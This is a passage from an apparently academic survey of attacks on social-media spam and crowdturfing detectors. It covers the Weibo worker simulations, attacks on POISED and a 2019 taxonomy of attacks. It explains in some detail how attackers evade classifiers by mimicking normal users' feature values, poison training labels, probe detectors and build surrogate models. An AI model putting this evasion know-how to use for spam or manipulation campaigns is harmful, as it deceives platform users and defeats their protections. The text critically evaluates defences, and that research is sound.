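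In a further test, the detector flagged 70 of 3,500 unlabelled accounts. The researchers inspected the 70 and found 37 spammers, 25 promotional advertisers and eight harmless accounts. They counted the advertisers as correct detections and reported a success rate of 88.6%. But their own definition of spam requires malicious content, so only 53% of the flagged accounts were spammers by that definition.

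### Spam drift and its causes

Spam drift is a change over time in the statistics of spam, such as the number of links it contains or the age of the accounts that send it. Because of this drift, a random forest that Chen and colleagues trained on a single day's tweets and did not update missed most spam by the ninth day. Thomas found that the error rate of a link classifier also rose, though more slowly, unless he retrained it.

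Drift can occur even when no spammer changes behavior. In an invented population of 1,000 spam accounts, half send crude spam, which a detector catches 90% of the time, and half send subtler spam, which it catches 20% of the time. Its overall detection rate is 55%. If the platform suspends 450 of the crude accounts and 100 of the subtler ones, 400 of the remaining 450 accounts send subtler spam, and the same detector's overall rate falls to 28%.

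Spam also changes for commercial reasons. Campaigns end, advertisers change products and links move to new addresses. Activity by the accounts in Thomas's data peaked before the December holidays. The labels can change too, because Safe Browsing may list a link next week that it does not list today. Two researchers who label the same tweets on different days would therefore measure different amounts of drift.

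Better evidence of evasion would connect the change to a particular defence. For example, a platform could start enforcing a rule against duplicate tweets for a random half of its accounts and see whether spammers in that half vary their wording more than the rest. Outside researchers could not run such an experiment on Twitter.

### Social spambots

By the middle of the 2010s, researchers were describing social spambots, automated accounts built to look like genuine users. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, studied three groups of them. The first retweeted each post by a candidate for mayor of Rome within minutes. Its accounts had stolen photographs, invented biographies and thousands of followers, most of them genuine. The second promoted Talnts, an app for hiring artists, and the third advertised products sold on Amazon. The researchers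 compared these groups with genuine users who had answered a question on Twitter, some older kinds of spambot, and fake followers they had bought.

They first checked which accounts Twitter had suspended after several years:

| Group | Suspended accounts |
|---|---|
| Genuine users | 6 of 3,474 (0.2%) |
| Retweeters of the Rome candidate | 46 of 994 (4.6%) |
| Promoters of Talnts | 134 of 3,457 (3.9%) |
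| Advertisers of Amazon products | 0 of 467 (0%) |
| Spam accounts from Yang and colleagues | 86 of 1,000 (8.6%) |
| Accounts that sent scam links | 99 of 100 (99%) |
| Bought fake followers | 2,462 of 3,351 (73.5%) |

These low rates are compatible with the 77% that Twitter suspended within a day in Thomas's data, because Thomas started from accounts that Twitter had caught, while Cresci and colleagues mostly started from accounts they had found or bought themselves. An account that survived was not necessarily well disguised. Cresci and colleagues considered the accounts from Yang and colleagues easy enough to recognise that they used some to test their human judges, yet Twitter had suspended fewer than one in ten. Twitter may have missed them, or it may have had other reasons for leaving them alone.

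The judges were 247 Twitter users recruited through a crowdsourcing site, each of whom had to answer more than 70% of the test questions correctly. At least three judges classified each account, and the majority decided. They recognised 91% of traditional spambots and 92% of genuine users but only 24% of social spambots (328 out of 1,393). The judges saw one account at a time, so they lacked the evidence the researchers had used to identify the bots, which was similar behaviour across whole groups of accounts.

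The team then tested published detectors on two sets of accounts, each half genuine and half bots. BotOrNot?, later renamed Botometer, and the detector by Yang and colleagues scored accounts individually. A method by Miller and colleagues grouped accounts by 126 features, most of them drawn from the text. Ahmed and Abulaish's method connected accounts that used links, hashtags, mentions and retweets in similar ways, then looked for clusters. Cresci's team contributed "digital DNA", which writes each account's actions as a string of letters and looks for accounts that share an unusually long stretch. The table gives the share of bots that each method detected.

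| Method | Retweeters of the Rome candidate | Advertisers of Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot? | 21% | 95% |
| Yang and colleagues | 17% | 41% |
| Miller and colleagues | 36% | 31% |
| Ahmed and Abulaish, modified | 94% | 94% |
| Digital DNA | 97% | 86% |

Cresci and colleagues concluded that detectors should look at groups, because even well-disguised bots leave traces when many of them work towards the same goal. The results for the Rome retweeters support this. The Amazon results are more mixed, since BotOrNot? detected nearly all of those bots individually. Its other published figures for that set need caution, however, because a precision of 0.635 is inconsistent with the reported detection rate and a false positive rate of about 2% if half of the accounts are bots.

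The poor result for Yang and colleagues' detector also has more than one possible explanation. The spambots may have evaded its features, and having thousands of genuine followers would certainly have helped them. But Cresci and colleagues had trained the detector on its original data, which consisted of accounts that posted malicious links, so it had not learned to find accounts that retweeted a politician or advertised on Amazon. Evasion also doesn't explain why it flagged about 15% of genuine users, compared with 1% or less in its designers' 2013 tests.

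This comparison favoured the group methods. The researchers had found the bots through their shared behaviour, so bots that coordinated less obviously would not have been in the data. Ahmed and Abulaish's method initially put all the accounts in one cluster and worked only after Cresci's team replaced part of it. And as with the features of Yang and colleagues, these spammers had no reason yet to avoid group detection.

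### Working out what the spammer knew

These observations show that spammers adapted, but the same observation often fits more than one kind of attack. Suppose a spammer fills an account with harmless quotations. If a detector that has already been trained passes the account, this is evasion. If the platform also labels the account as legitimate and retrains the detector on it, the quotations poison the training data. Somebody who can see only the account cannot tell whether the poisoning happened or whether the spammer intended it. Similarly, an account that Twitter suspends within a day might have been disposable, or its owner might have been probing to learn what Twitter would tolerate.

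The spammer's knowledge is just as hard to establish. Buying followers in order to follow more than 2,000 accounts required knowing only a public Twitter rule. Someone who varied the wording of tweets might have read a paper on duplicate detection, noticed which accounts disappeared, or bought a tool without knowing how any detector worked. The firm behind the Rome retweeters may have set out to fool voters and evaded the detectors by accident. To measure how much knowledge helps an attacker, researchers have to vary how much the attacker knows while keeping the detector the same, as they did in simulations with data from paid posters on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter.

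## The first simulated attacks on social-network detectors, 2014–2017

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Man vs. Machine*, built detectors for crowdturfing accounts on Weibo, whose owners were paid to post. They then varied what an attacker knew about the detectors and whether the attacker could access the training data. They describe this as the first test of crowdturfing detection against attackers who adapt. Nilizadeh, Zand and colleagues (2017), in *POISED*, simulated attacks on a detector of spam messages on Twitter.

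### Paid workers as attackers

The word "crowdturfing" combines "crowdsourcing" with "astroturfing", which means passing off a sponsored campaign as a spontaneous public movement. *Serf and Turf* (Wang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied two Chinese sites that organised it, Zhubajie and Sandaha. A customer pays for a campaign, the site offers it to workers as small tasks, and the workers submit a link or screenshot as proof. By September 2011 Zhubajie had listed about 76,000 such campaigns and had 169,000 workers. Most workers earned 11 cents per accepted task.

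These workers can pass any check that only stops software, such as a CAPTCHA. They also have a financial reason to avoid detection, because customers typically refused to pay for a post that a spam filter deleted within 24 hours. Customers also preferred workers with realistic, well-kept accounts. In their own test campaigns, the researchers paid about 31 cents instead of 15 for Weibo tasks that required at least 3,000 followers.

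Customers still hire people to manipulate social media. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) reports five such campaigns on a marketplace where AI agents do the hiring. The researchers regard these tasks as a direct way around bot detection, because real people produce the accounts' behaviour.

### Detecting workers on Weibo

Zhubajie and Sandaha published which accounts had completed each task, since these records helped them attract new workers. In *Man vs. Machine*, Wang and colleagues used the records to label accounts as workers. By March 2013 they had collected 20,416 campaigns and 34,505 Weibo accounts. Weibo had already blocked 5,558 of the accounts, so the team worked with the other 28,947. For comparison they gathered 71,890 users who had verified their identity and 371,588 "active" users with at least 50 followers and 10 tweets. The results below compare workers with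 the active users, who were the harder group to tell apart from workers.

Several features from research on Twitter spam turned out to be of little use on their own. Most worker accounts had more followers than accounts they followed, and more than 75% had been active for at least a year. Yang and colleagues had rated account age as one of the hardest features to evade, but a worker with an established account doesn't need to evade it. Workers stood out more in how they used their accounts:

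| Family | Features | How workers differed from normal users |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | 9 | Little difference on most single features |
| Comments and retweets | 8 | 66% had exchanged comments with at most one other user |
| Posting software | 5 | They sent about 10% of tweets from mobile apps, against 36–46% |
| Bursts | 12 | They more often posted several tweets less than a minute apart |
| Regularity | 1 | The intervals between their tweets were more regular |

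The team tried six classifiers and attacked the four most accurate: a random forest, a J48 decision tree, and two support vector machines (SVMs), one with a polynomial boundary and the other with a radial one. An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.

The 95–99% accuracy reported in the study's abstract is that of the random forest. When tested on all workers, it wrongly flagged 6.2% of active users and missed 3.4% of workers, an accuracy of about 95%. It was 99% accurate on "professionals", workers who had completed more than 100 tasks. Professionals were 8.9% of the workers but did 90% of the tasks. The polynomial SVM was about 90% accurate on all workers.

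These tests used equal numbers of workers and normal users. With up to ten normal users per professional worker, accuracy stayed above 98% and the false positive rate was at most 1.5%. At ten to one, a 1.5% false positive rate would still mean about 13% of flagged accounts belonged to normal users.

In *The Dark Side of Micro-Task Marketplaces*, Lee, Webb and Ge (2014) classified offers on Fiverr, a site for small paid jobs, with 97.35% accuracy. Their classifier screens tasks before anyone carries them out, so a change in how workers use their social-media accounts would not affect it directly.

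### Evasion with full and limited knowledge

For the evasion tests, Wang and colleagues trained the classifiers on half of the data and simulated attacks with the workers in the other half. Each simulated attacker replaced the values of some of a worker's features with the medians for normal users. The attackers differed in how they chose which features to change.

The best-informed attacker knew the trained detector and tried every combination of features for each worker until one got past it. Another attacker with full knowledge looked for a single list of features that would work for as many workers as possible, like one a crowdturfing site might give them.

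The team considered such searches unrealistic. To probe the detector, an attacker would have to create millions of profiles with controlled features and wait to see which ones Weibo banned. The more limited attackers knew the list of features and the typical values for normal users, but nothing about the trained classifier. They began with the features on which a worker was furthest from normal, and measured this in one of two ways:

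value distance = |worker's value − normal median| ÷ (normal maximum − normal minimum)

percentile distance = |worker's percentile among normal users − 50| ÷ 100

The choice of measure can greatly affect whether a worker changes a feature, and how early. Suppose the median normal user has 200 followers, the most popular has 10 million, and a worker has 2,000, more than 90% of normal users have. The value distance is about 0.0002, so the worker would not change the follower count. The percentile distance is 0.4, close to its maximum of 0.5, so the worker would change it early.

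| How the attacker chose features | Features changed | Workers who evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination for each worker | 1 | 20–50%, depending on the classifier |
| Best combination for each worker | 5 | 99%, against all four classifiers |
| Best single list for all workers | 15 | 99%, against all four classifiers |
| Largest percentile distance | 15 | Up to 98% (polynomial SVM) |
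| Largest value distance | 15 | Up to 91% (polynomial SVM) |
| At random | 15 | Under 40% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that evasion is very effective with complete knowledge and much less effective under realistic constraints. This is true if the attacker with complete knowledge uses the best combination for each worker. But against the polynomial SVM, an attacker who used percentile distance did almost as well as one who knew the detector and gave all workers the same list. The random forest and J48 resisted the distance-based attacks better than the SVMs did. Both tree-based detectors were more vulnerable to percentile distance than to value distance, probably because decision trees split accounts at thresholds, so the splits depend on the order of the values rather than the size of the gaps between them.

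Typical values for normal users were easy to estimate. A random sample of 0.1% of active users, or about 370 accounts, gave medians that were accurate enough for most purposes. The attacks were nearly as effective even when the estimates were off by up to 25 percentile points. The limited attacker's main obstacle was therefore uncertainty about the detector's boundary between workers and normal users.

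The assumption that nobody could probe the detector may favour the defender. Weibo had blocked 16% of the accounts in the sites' records, and customers checked whether posts survived. A site that collected these outcomes would have thousands of examples of what Weibo did and did not block, without creating any profiles. The team did not simulate an attacker with this information.

The number of changed features is also a poor measure of effort. All 12 burst features and the regularity feature depend on when an account posts, so a worker who waits longer between tweets might change 13 features at once. Getting other people to comment is harder, even if it changes only a few features. The simulation treated every feature as equally hard to change. It also let each feature change independently, so an attacker could alter an account's follower count without altering its ratio of accounts followed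 to followers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications.

### False records and changed behaviour

The poisoning attacks require the help of a crowdturfing site's administrators. The detector's labels came from the site's records, so an administrator could corrupt them by listing normal accounts as workers. The researchers simulated this with 14,000 accounts in each class of the training data, tested the result on 28,000 other accounts, and repeated the experiment ten times. They raised the number of false entries until these made up almost half of the worker class and a quarter of all the training data.

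When the normal accounts were chosen at random, the polynomial SVM's false positive rate rose by less than five percentage points, while the rates for the random forest and J48 rose by more than ten. False negative rates rose by less than two points. The attack therefore hid few workers, but it made the detectors flag more legitimate users, which is an availability violation in the three-axis classification from email research.

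Adding carefully chosen accounts did more damage and could raise the error rate by more than 20 points. The researchers tried adding only normal users who received comments on more than half of their tweets, and then only users with fewer than 150 followers. The SVMs were again the most robust, and J48's results varied widely from run to run.

These attacks needed far more poison than the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for which 1% of the training mail was enough. One likely reason is that an email can carry tens of thousands of words of the attacker's choice, while each false entry on Weibo contributed the 35 feature values of a real user. A site would also have to limit the false entries, because they make it harder for customers to find suitable workers. Defenders can further reduce the effect by combining records from several sites.

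Wang and colleagues also added workers to the normal class. All four classifiers then missed more workers, though the random forest missed the fewest. The team thought this attack would be difficult in practice, because the defender can draw normal users from the whole of Weibo. However, the normal class may have included some workers even without an attack, because the team had removed only accounts listed on known crowdturfing sites, and *Serf and Turf* had found 14 groups on the messaging service QQ that organised similar work less openly.

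In the other form of poisoning, the administrators leave the records accurate and change how the workers behave. For example, they might require a delay between tasks or provide software that hides how a worker posts. The researchers simulated this by giving workers the same distribution of feature values as normal users, in both training and testing. The next table shows the effect of changing all the features they considered easy to alter: posting software, bursts and regularity.

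| Classifier | False positive rate, before → after | False negative rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.2% → 5.8% | 3.4% → 4.2% |
| J48 | 6.7% → 8.3% | 6.8% → 8.5% |
| Radial SVM | 7.7% → 8.6% | 10.1% → 13.2% |
| Polynomial SVM | 7.9% → 7.7% | 12.1% → 15.2% |

The attack covered 18 of the 35 features, but it raised the random forest's miss rate by only 0.8 percentage points. In the evasion tests, changing 15 features had been enough for 99% of workers to pass. Those attackers could choose any features, including ones that are hard to change, and the detector had not been trained on workers who behaved in the new way. In this attack, the classifiers were trained on the changed accounts, with correct labels, and could rely on the features that still distinguished workers from ordinary users.

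Profile and interaction features are harder to change because workers need followers to reach an audience and rarely use their accounts for conversation. A site that rejected unconvincing accounts would lose much of its workforce. Changing the interaction features raised the error rate by at most about four points, in J48, so false entries in the records were the more harmful kind of poisoning.

Customers may also replace paid workers with software. Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, used a language model to write fake Yelp reviews. An attacker could then control the rate of posting to avoid the bursts that make paid campaigns easy to detect.

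### Accuracy and robustness

Wang and colleagues report that models were consistently more vulnerable to attack the more accurately they fit their training data, especially when the data came from a small and uniform population. The best evidence comes from the detectors for professionals, which were more accurate than the detectors for all workers but easier to evade. Poisoning also increased their error rates proportionally more. The researchers explain that a detector trained on professionals flags only strongly worker-like behaviour, so a worker can evade it by acting slightly more like a normal user.

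Comparisons between algorithms support the trade-off between accuracy and robustness less well. J48 was more accurate than the SVMs and, as expected, suffered more from false entries in the worker class, but it also resisted the distance-based evasion attacks better. The researchers present the random forest as an exception that was both accurate and robust. It was the hardest to evade when each worker used the best combination of features, and it was least affected by workers in the normal class. However, normal accounts in the worker class raised its false positive rate at least twice as much as the polynomial SVM's.

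Therefore, no classifier was the most robust against every attack. Wang and colleagues suggest combining several, but they did not test this. A combination would make sense if an attack that defeats one classifier often fails against another.

### Classifying messages by where they spread

Workers who maintain convincing accounts can evade detectors that judge accounts one at a time. POISED instead classifies messages by the communities in which they appear. Its designers observed that people tend to follow others with similar interests, so they expected an ordinary message to spread through communities interested in its subject, and spam to appear wherever the spammer controls accounts.

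The system works in five steps:

1. It divides the network of follow links into communities, whose members have many links to one another and few to outsiders.
2. It joins each user's tweets into blocks of 20 and assigns each block one of 500 topics. A community's topics are those of its members.
3. It groups tweets that share at least four consecutive words.
4. For each group, it counts how many of the tweets appeared in communities interested in each topic, and divides these counts by their total.
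5. A classifier learns from labelled groups which patterns are typical of spam. It also uses the number of users who posted a group's messages, divided by the number of messages.

Nilizadeh and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with three communities, and the following example adds topics to them. Community A is interested in football and music, B in football and cooking, and C in football, travel and films. Two copies of a message appear in A and one in B. The counts are three for football, two for music, one for cooking and zero for travel and films. Dividing each count by the total, six, gives 0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0 and 0. The message may be about something else, such as shoes, because the system uses only the interests of the communities it reached.

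In December 2015 the researchers collected tweets from 300 neighbourhoods, each consisting of a randomly chosen Twitter user and the accounts connected to that user. Fourteen security researchers labelled the 5,000 largest groups of similar messages, with three people judging each group. The smallest group contained 68 tweets, so the study provides no evidence about smaller campaigns. After leaving out neighbourhoods with too few examples, the team tested POISED on 2,896 groups from 202 neighbourhoods.

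POISED detected 93% of spam with a precision of 91%. Those figures count automatic posts from apps, such as fitness updates and horoscopes, as spam. Counting them as legitimate raised the detection rate to 95% but lowered precision to 85%. POISED also needs a message to spread before it can classify it. With information from only 30% of the communities, its precision was still 90%, but it detected only 75% of spam.

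### Spam that imitates an ordinary message

In the simulated attack on POISED, the spammer tries to make spam spread like a legitimate message. Nilizadeh and colleagues assume that in some communities, which they call compromised, the spammer controls enough fake or stolen accounts to copy a legitimate message's number of posts and posters. In the other communities, the spammer has no control over how the spam spreads.

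In their example, a spammer has compromised 50 of 200 communities and sees that certain legitimate messages always appear in 30 of the 50. The spammer posts spam in those 30 in similar proportions. The spam still spreads in its original way through the other 150 communities, which may expose it.

The researchers chose the compromised communities at random, replaced the pattern of the spam in them with that of a legitimate message, and averaged three runs for each share. In the evasion test, they changed only the spam in the test set. In the poisoning test, they changed the spam in both the training and test sets but kept the correct labels.

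| Share of communities compromised | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | F-measure 90% | F-measure 90% |
| 30% | Precision 82%, detection rate 87% | Precision 75%, detection rate 52% |
| 100% | F-measure 65% | F-measure 15% |

At 30%, the F-measure works out at about 84% under poisoning and 61% under evasion. Nilizadeh and colleagues describe POISED as resilient because a spammer needs extensive knowledge of the network to do serious damage. The poisoning results support this at 30%, but in the evasion test POISED missed 48% of spam at that level, compared with 5–7% in the ordinary tests. With every community compromised, its F-measure under poisoning was 65%. A detector that flagged everything would have scored slightly higher, at 67%, because the test data contained equal numbers of spam and legitimate groups.

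Two choices in the tests may have made POISED look more robust than it was. In the evasion tests, the training set still contained the original version of every spam group whose altered version was in the test set, so at low levels of compromise the altered spam was close to examples used to train the classifier. In the poisoning tests, the researchers balanced the data with synthetic examples based on real ones before splitting it for cross-validation, so near-copies could end up in both the training and test sets.

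The researchers consider the poisoning test more realistic because a platform would update its training data and probably include the spammer's messages. But the test's realism depends on how quickly the platform updates, since spam links on Twitter received most of their clicks on the first day. If the platform retrains POISED a week after a new campaign starts, the evasion results better indicate how much of that campaign gets through.

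### Labels, knowledge and cost

The two studies use "poisoning" for attackers with different powers. In the Weibo study, the administrators control the source of the labels and can make normal users appear to be workers. In the POISED study, the spammer changes the spam, but the researchers label it correctly. This is much closer to the Weibo workers who changed their behaviour before the detector trained on them. Both of those attacks did less harm than evading a detector that had not yet seen the changed behaviour, but these mild results do not show that a detector can tolerate wrong labels.

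Wrong labels could be a problem for POISED in practice. Nilizadeh and colleagues suggest that Twitter could build the training data from user reports, but some reports may be false. Their test used labels from security researchers, so it does not measure the effect of false reports. By late 2013, Zhubajie had begun to show its records only to verified active participants. Wang and colleagues point out that a defender could still pose as a customer, offer tasks and note which accounts carried them out. The resulting labels would not depend on the site's published list.

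The attackers also need different knowledge. A Weibo worker who uses the distance-based attacks must know which features the detector uses and how normal users behave, and can learn most of this from published papers and a few hundred profiles. A spammer who attacks POISED must see how legitimate messages spread within the compromised communities and how many people post them, but doesn't need to know the classifier's weights. Nilizadeh and colleagues did not let the spammer choose the most useful communities, so a spammer who knew the whole network might do more damage with the same share.

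Neither study gives the price of an attack. Reaching 30% of communities might not cost much, because the median neighbourhood in the POISED data had only four communities, and the median community had six members. The 300 neighbourhoods contained 2,283 communities in total. Customers on Zhubajie paid an average of 18 cents for a microblog task in 2011, and at that price one post in each of 30% of the communities would cost about $123. This is a rough lower limit, because the spammer would have to find workers who already belonged to the right communities, and might need several in each. But paid workers have real social ties, and recruiting them could cost less than building fake accounts that other users accept.

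A spammer might evade POISED by rewording messages instead of compromising communities. POISED can follow a campaign only if it groups the messages as similar, which it does by checking for four consecutive words in common. Spammers on Twitter already had rewording tools such as Spinbot. Nilizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rewording could defeat this grouping and suggest a more sophisticated measure of similarity, but their simulations did not change the wording of any message.

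## The 2019 taxonomy of attacks on Twitter spam detectors

The simulations with Weibo workers and with POISED each covered a few attacks on one detector design. Imam and Vassilios Vassilakis, of the University of York, aimed to survey all the attacks that Twitter spam detectors might face. They took their taxonomy's axes from email research, wrote ten attack scenarios, and illustrated most of them with spam tweets from trending Arabic hashtags.

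The scenarios are hypothetical. Imam and Vassilakis did not attack a detector or measure an error rate. They describe their list as the first step towards evaluating robustness, with simulation as a later step.

Imam posted the survey as a sole-author preprint in May 2019, and *Robotics* published the peer-reviewed version, with Vassilakis as co-author, that July. Both versions contain the same ten scenarios and summary table. The journal version adds a diagram of the taxonomy and a new example, a spam tweet with fake comments underneath. The preprint gives the simulations as the next step, but the journal version first calls for a detector that can handle several types of spam, including text inside images.

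### Four groups and ten types

For each scenario, Imam and Vassilakis chose when the attack happens and what it violates. They then stated the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and listed the steps. They assumed the attacker knows either everything about the detector or nothing, to cover both extremes.

The taxonomy sorts attacks into four groups by their timing and by whether they violate integrity or availability. Privacy has no group of its own, although half of the scenarios involve a privacy violation.

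| Attack type | Timing | Group | Violations listed | Assumed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Integrity | Integrity | Complete |
| Probing and red herring | Training | Integrity | Integrity, privacy | None |
| Probing and label flipping | Training | Integrity | Integrity, privacy | None |
| Poisoning | Training | Availability | Availability | Complete |
| Dictionary | Training | Availability | Availability, integrity | Complete |
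| Probing | Test | Integrity | Privacy | None |
| Good word | Test | Integrity | Integrity | Complete |
| Probing and reverse engineering | Test | Integrity | Integrity, privacy | None |
| Denial of service and evasion | Test | Availability | Availability, integrity | Complete |
| Probing and denial of service | Test | Availability | Availability, integrity, privacy | None |

### Getting tweets into the training data

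The five training-time attacks all depend on Twitter collecting the attacker's tweets and retraining its detector on them. Imam and Vassilakis suggest posting under trending hashtags, which many people read and Twitter might sample. Three of the five scenarios end with the attacker hoping that Twitter will use the tweets.

In the first poisoning scenario, the attacker writes tweets that look ordinary but contain something typical of spam, such as a malicious link. If Twitter labels them as legitimate, the retrained detector becomes more tolerant of similar spam. The example is a spam tweet with no spam words, phone number or hashtag, from an account with a photograph, a description and a fair number of followers. It got past Twitter's detector, so Twitter might well have treated it as legitimate in later training, though nothing indicates that Twitter trained on it.

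The second poisoning scenario also mixes spam with ordinary content, but its goal is to make the detector unreliable in general. Imam and Vassilakis say that the attacker would have to contaminate a very large share of the training data, perhaps with the help of paid workers or bots. In the preprint, Imam illustrated both kinds of poisoning with the same tweet. This is partly defensible, because the tweet's effect depends on its label, which neither scenario specifies. The detector learns to accept spam if the tweet is labelled as legitimate, and to treat ordinary words as signs of spam if it is labelled as spam.

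The dictionary attack requires the attacker's tweets to be labelled as spam in the training data. The attacker fills them with words and phrases that legitimate users often use, so that a detector trained on them flags legitimate tweets. This would take far more messages on Twitter than it did against SpamBayes, where each attack email could hold 90,000 words. A tweet in 2019 was limited to 280 characters, or about 45 English words, so covering that vocabulary once would take around 2,000 tweets. Matching the 101 attack emails in the original experiment would take about 200,000 tweets, while the SpamBayes filter had only 10,000 other messages to learn from. Imam and Vassilakis do not discuss this difference.

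### The phone number as a false cue

In a red herring attack, the attacker plants a feature and later drops it. Imam and Vassilakis illustrate this with two tweets. One contains a phone number as text. Such tweets had become more common, and some researchers had proposed using phone numbers to recognise spam. The other tweet has the number in an image, where a text-only detector cannot find it.

The original attack worked on Polygraph because Polygraph's signatures required every planted feature to be present. Many spam detectors add up evidence instead, so leaving out one feature only lowers the score. Suppose a detector flags tweets that score above 2, and gives 1.4 points for a drug's name and 1 for a link. An advertisement containing both gets 2.4 points. The spammer then adds phone numbers to thousands of advertisements, and Twitter retrains the detector on those advertisements.

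The effect depends on how the detector learns. A method that fits all its weights together might shift some of the weight to the phone number, giving 0.9 to the name, 0.6 to the link and 1.2 to the number. An advertisement without the number would then score 1.5 and pass. A simple naive Bayes filter calculates each word's weight separately, so it would still give 1.4 to the name and 1 to the link, and would catch the advertisement with or without the number. These figures are invented, but they show why a red herring attack has to be tested on each type of detector.

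Another, simpler explanation for the two tweets is that the seller included a phone number so that customers could call, and moved it into an image when text with numbers started to disappear. That would be ordinary evasion, not a red herring. To support the red herring explanation, Imam and Vassilakis needed evidence that the spammer planted the number to mislead the detector and that Twitter's detector had learned to use it, which a proposal in a research paper does not show.

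### Labels that a spammer cannot change

Label flipping means giving training examples the wrong label. Imam and Vassilakis cite an experiment in which randomly flipping about 40% of the labels reduced a classifier's accuracy. In their scenario, the attacker first probes the detector, then flips the labels of the tweets nearest to its decision boundary or farthest from it, or flips labels at random after learning nothing from probing. The attacker then posts the tweets under trending hashtags.

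The scenario leaves out how posting a tweet could change its label. Twitter, its contractors or its users supply the labels, and a person posting a tweet has no field for entering one. In the Weibo simulation, flipping labels made sense because the attackers ran the site whose records the researchers used as labels.

A spammer could influence labels indirectly, for example by writing a tweet that a human labeller would misjudge, but this is the same as the first poisoning scenario. The other routes are to file false reports or to work as a paid labeller. Imam and Vassilakis do not include either route in the attack, though they warn in their discussion of defences that crowdsourced labels can be noisy.

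### Probes and hidden words

In the example of probing, a spammer posts three tweets advertising the same weight-loss products. The first has text, a link and an image, the second has text and an image, and the third has only text. Imam and Vassilakis say that if Twitter removes the first, the spammer learns that the detector may use a blacklist of links.

The spammer can draw that conclusion only by comparing all three tweets. If only the first disappears, the link probably made the difference. If the first two disappear, the image is a more likely cause, and if all three do, it could be the text or the account. Even the clearest result is weak evidence, because a link that is harmless on its own may have pushed the total score over the threshold, or a user may have reported the tweet. The spammer would have to repeat the comparison with other accounts and at other times. The sellers may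 not have planned such a test, since advertisers commonly try several formats to see which brings in the most customers.

The taxonomy's example of a good-word attack is a tweet that describes Viagra without naming it and shows the name only in an image. This is evasion by removing the incriminating word, whereas the attack that Lowd and Meek measured on email left the advertisement unchanged and added harmless words to outweigh it. The two attacks call for different defenses, because software that reads text in images could recover the drug's name but would not help against a tweet padded with harmless words.

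In reverse engineering, the attacker uses the results of probing to train a surrogate model, tries out spam on the surrogate, and posts whatever gets past it. The attacker can test any number of versions on the surrogate without Twitter noticing. Imam and Vassilakis do not estimate how many probes a useful surrogate would need. The active attacks on email filters took thousands of test messages, and a spammer on Twitter might lose an account every few probes.

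### Flooding a hashtag with images

Imam and Vassilakis also found an account that had posted a large number of tweets under one hashtag, each containing only an image. They present this as a denial-of-service attack. Images take longer to process than text, so enough of them could overload the detector. Meanwhile, users of the hashtag cannot find the legitimate tweets. The two denial-of-service scenarios differ only in whether the attacker already knows the detector or has to probe it first.

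The example combines three effects that a test would have to separate:

- Overload. The detector falls behind because each image takes time to analyse. What this does to users depends on the platform. If it publishes tweets before checking them, more spam gets through. If it checks them first, legitimate tweets appear late.
- Evasion. A detector that reads only text is not slowed down by images. It simply has nothing to read.
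- Crowding. Spam fills the hashtag and pushes legitimate tweets out of view. This harms users even if the detector works at its normal speed and later removes everything.

Only an overload targets the detector's speed, and Imam and Vassilakis had no measurements of how long Twitter took to process an image or whether the flood slowed this down. The example is clear evidence of crowding, but it is also compatible with evasion, which would make it an integrity violation.

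### Two tweets that stayed up

Imam and Vassilakis show two other spam tweets as evidence of a training-time availability attack. One contained a very common spam word and had been up for more than 52 minutes. The other had been up for more than five hours. They say the tweets escaped detection because of the attack.

The 2019 taxonomy gives spam that stays up as an example of the dictionary attack, but it includes no test of this, and the explanation fits poorly. A dictionary attack makes a detector flag too many legitimate tweets, which is the opposite error. The taxonomy also says that availability attacks overwhelm the system, but overload is how its test-time attacks work, and it requires no change to the training data.

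Five hours was also not unusual for Twitter spam, since nearly a quarter of the suspended accounts in Thomas's data had lasted more than a day. Twitter may have been worse at recognising spam in Arabic, or may have given little weight to a word that a human reader finds suspicious. A fair test would compare how long similar advertisements survived under flooded and quiet hashtags during the same hours. If they lasted longer under the flooded ones, that would be evidence of overload, but showing poisoning would also require evidence that the detector changed after retraining.

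### Axes that do not separate the attacks

Imam and Vassilakis mark all ten types as both targeted and indiscriminate, so the specificity axis does not distinguish between them. They also use "targeted" more broadly than email research, where a targeted attack concerned one message or a few. For them, a targeted attack concerns one kind of spam, such as weight-loss advertisements, even if there are thousands of tweets. This definition does not work for availability attacks, where what matters is whose legitimate tweets the detector blocks. The focused attack on SpamBayes, which was targeted in the original sense, has no entry of its own in the Twitter list.

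Imam and Vassilakis place probing in the integrity group, although the only violation they list for it is privacy and probing alone doesn't get any spam through. They seem to have put it there because spammers usually probe to evade detection later, but a spammer can also probe before poisoning or flooding, as three of their other scenarios show. A separate privacy group would have solved this problem.

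The privacy entries also depend entirely on the knowledge column, so they add no information. In all five scenarios where the attacker knows nothing, the attacker starts by probing, and Imam and Vassilakis list a privacy violation. They list none in the five where the attacker knows everything.

Imam and Vassilakis assume that the attacker has complete knowledge in both the good-word and the dictionary attack. This is doubtful, because neither attack required it in the email experiments. The assumption is reasonable for studying the worst case, but a reader could mistake it for a requirement and conclude that these attacks are harder than they are.

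None of the scenarios involves an attacker with partial knowledge, although Imam and Vassilakis include that category in their account of the general framework. Most real spammers probably have partial knowledge, as did the more limited attackers in the Weibo simulation.

### What the list is good for

Some of these objections matter less if the list is treated as a source of ideas for experiments rather than a set of mutually exclusive categories. An attack can have several goals, and its specificity often depends on how the attacker carries it out. In 2019 there were few simulated attacks on social-network detectors to classify, so the scenarios had to come from other fields.

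Distinguishing attacks by timing works well because timing determines which defences could help. Imam and Vassilakis also sort defences this way, and take most of them from email research. For training-time attacks, they add training several classifiers on different samples of the data. They warn that screening training data becomes very difficult when poisoned and ordinary tweets look alike, as in their first scenario. For test-time attacks, they expect randomised responses to be less effective on Twitter. They also mention a proposal to run two classifiers side by side and check any post that the two classify differently against labelled examples.

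Whatever the spammers intended, the examples from Arabic hashtags show advertisers moving phone numbers and drug names into images, which a text-only detector would miss. The tweet with fake comments shows that a spammer can also manipulate interaction features, which the Weibo study had treated as difficult to change. Imam and Vassilakis did not count the tweets they examined or explain how they chose the examples, so the examples show that these tricks existed but not how common they were.

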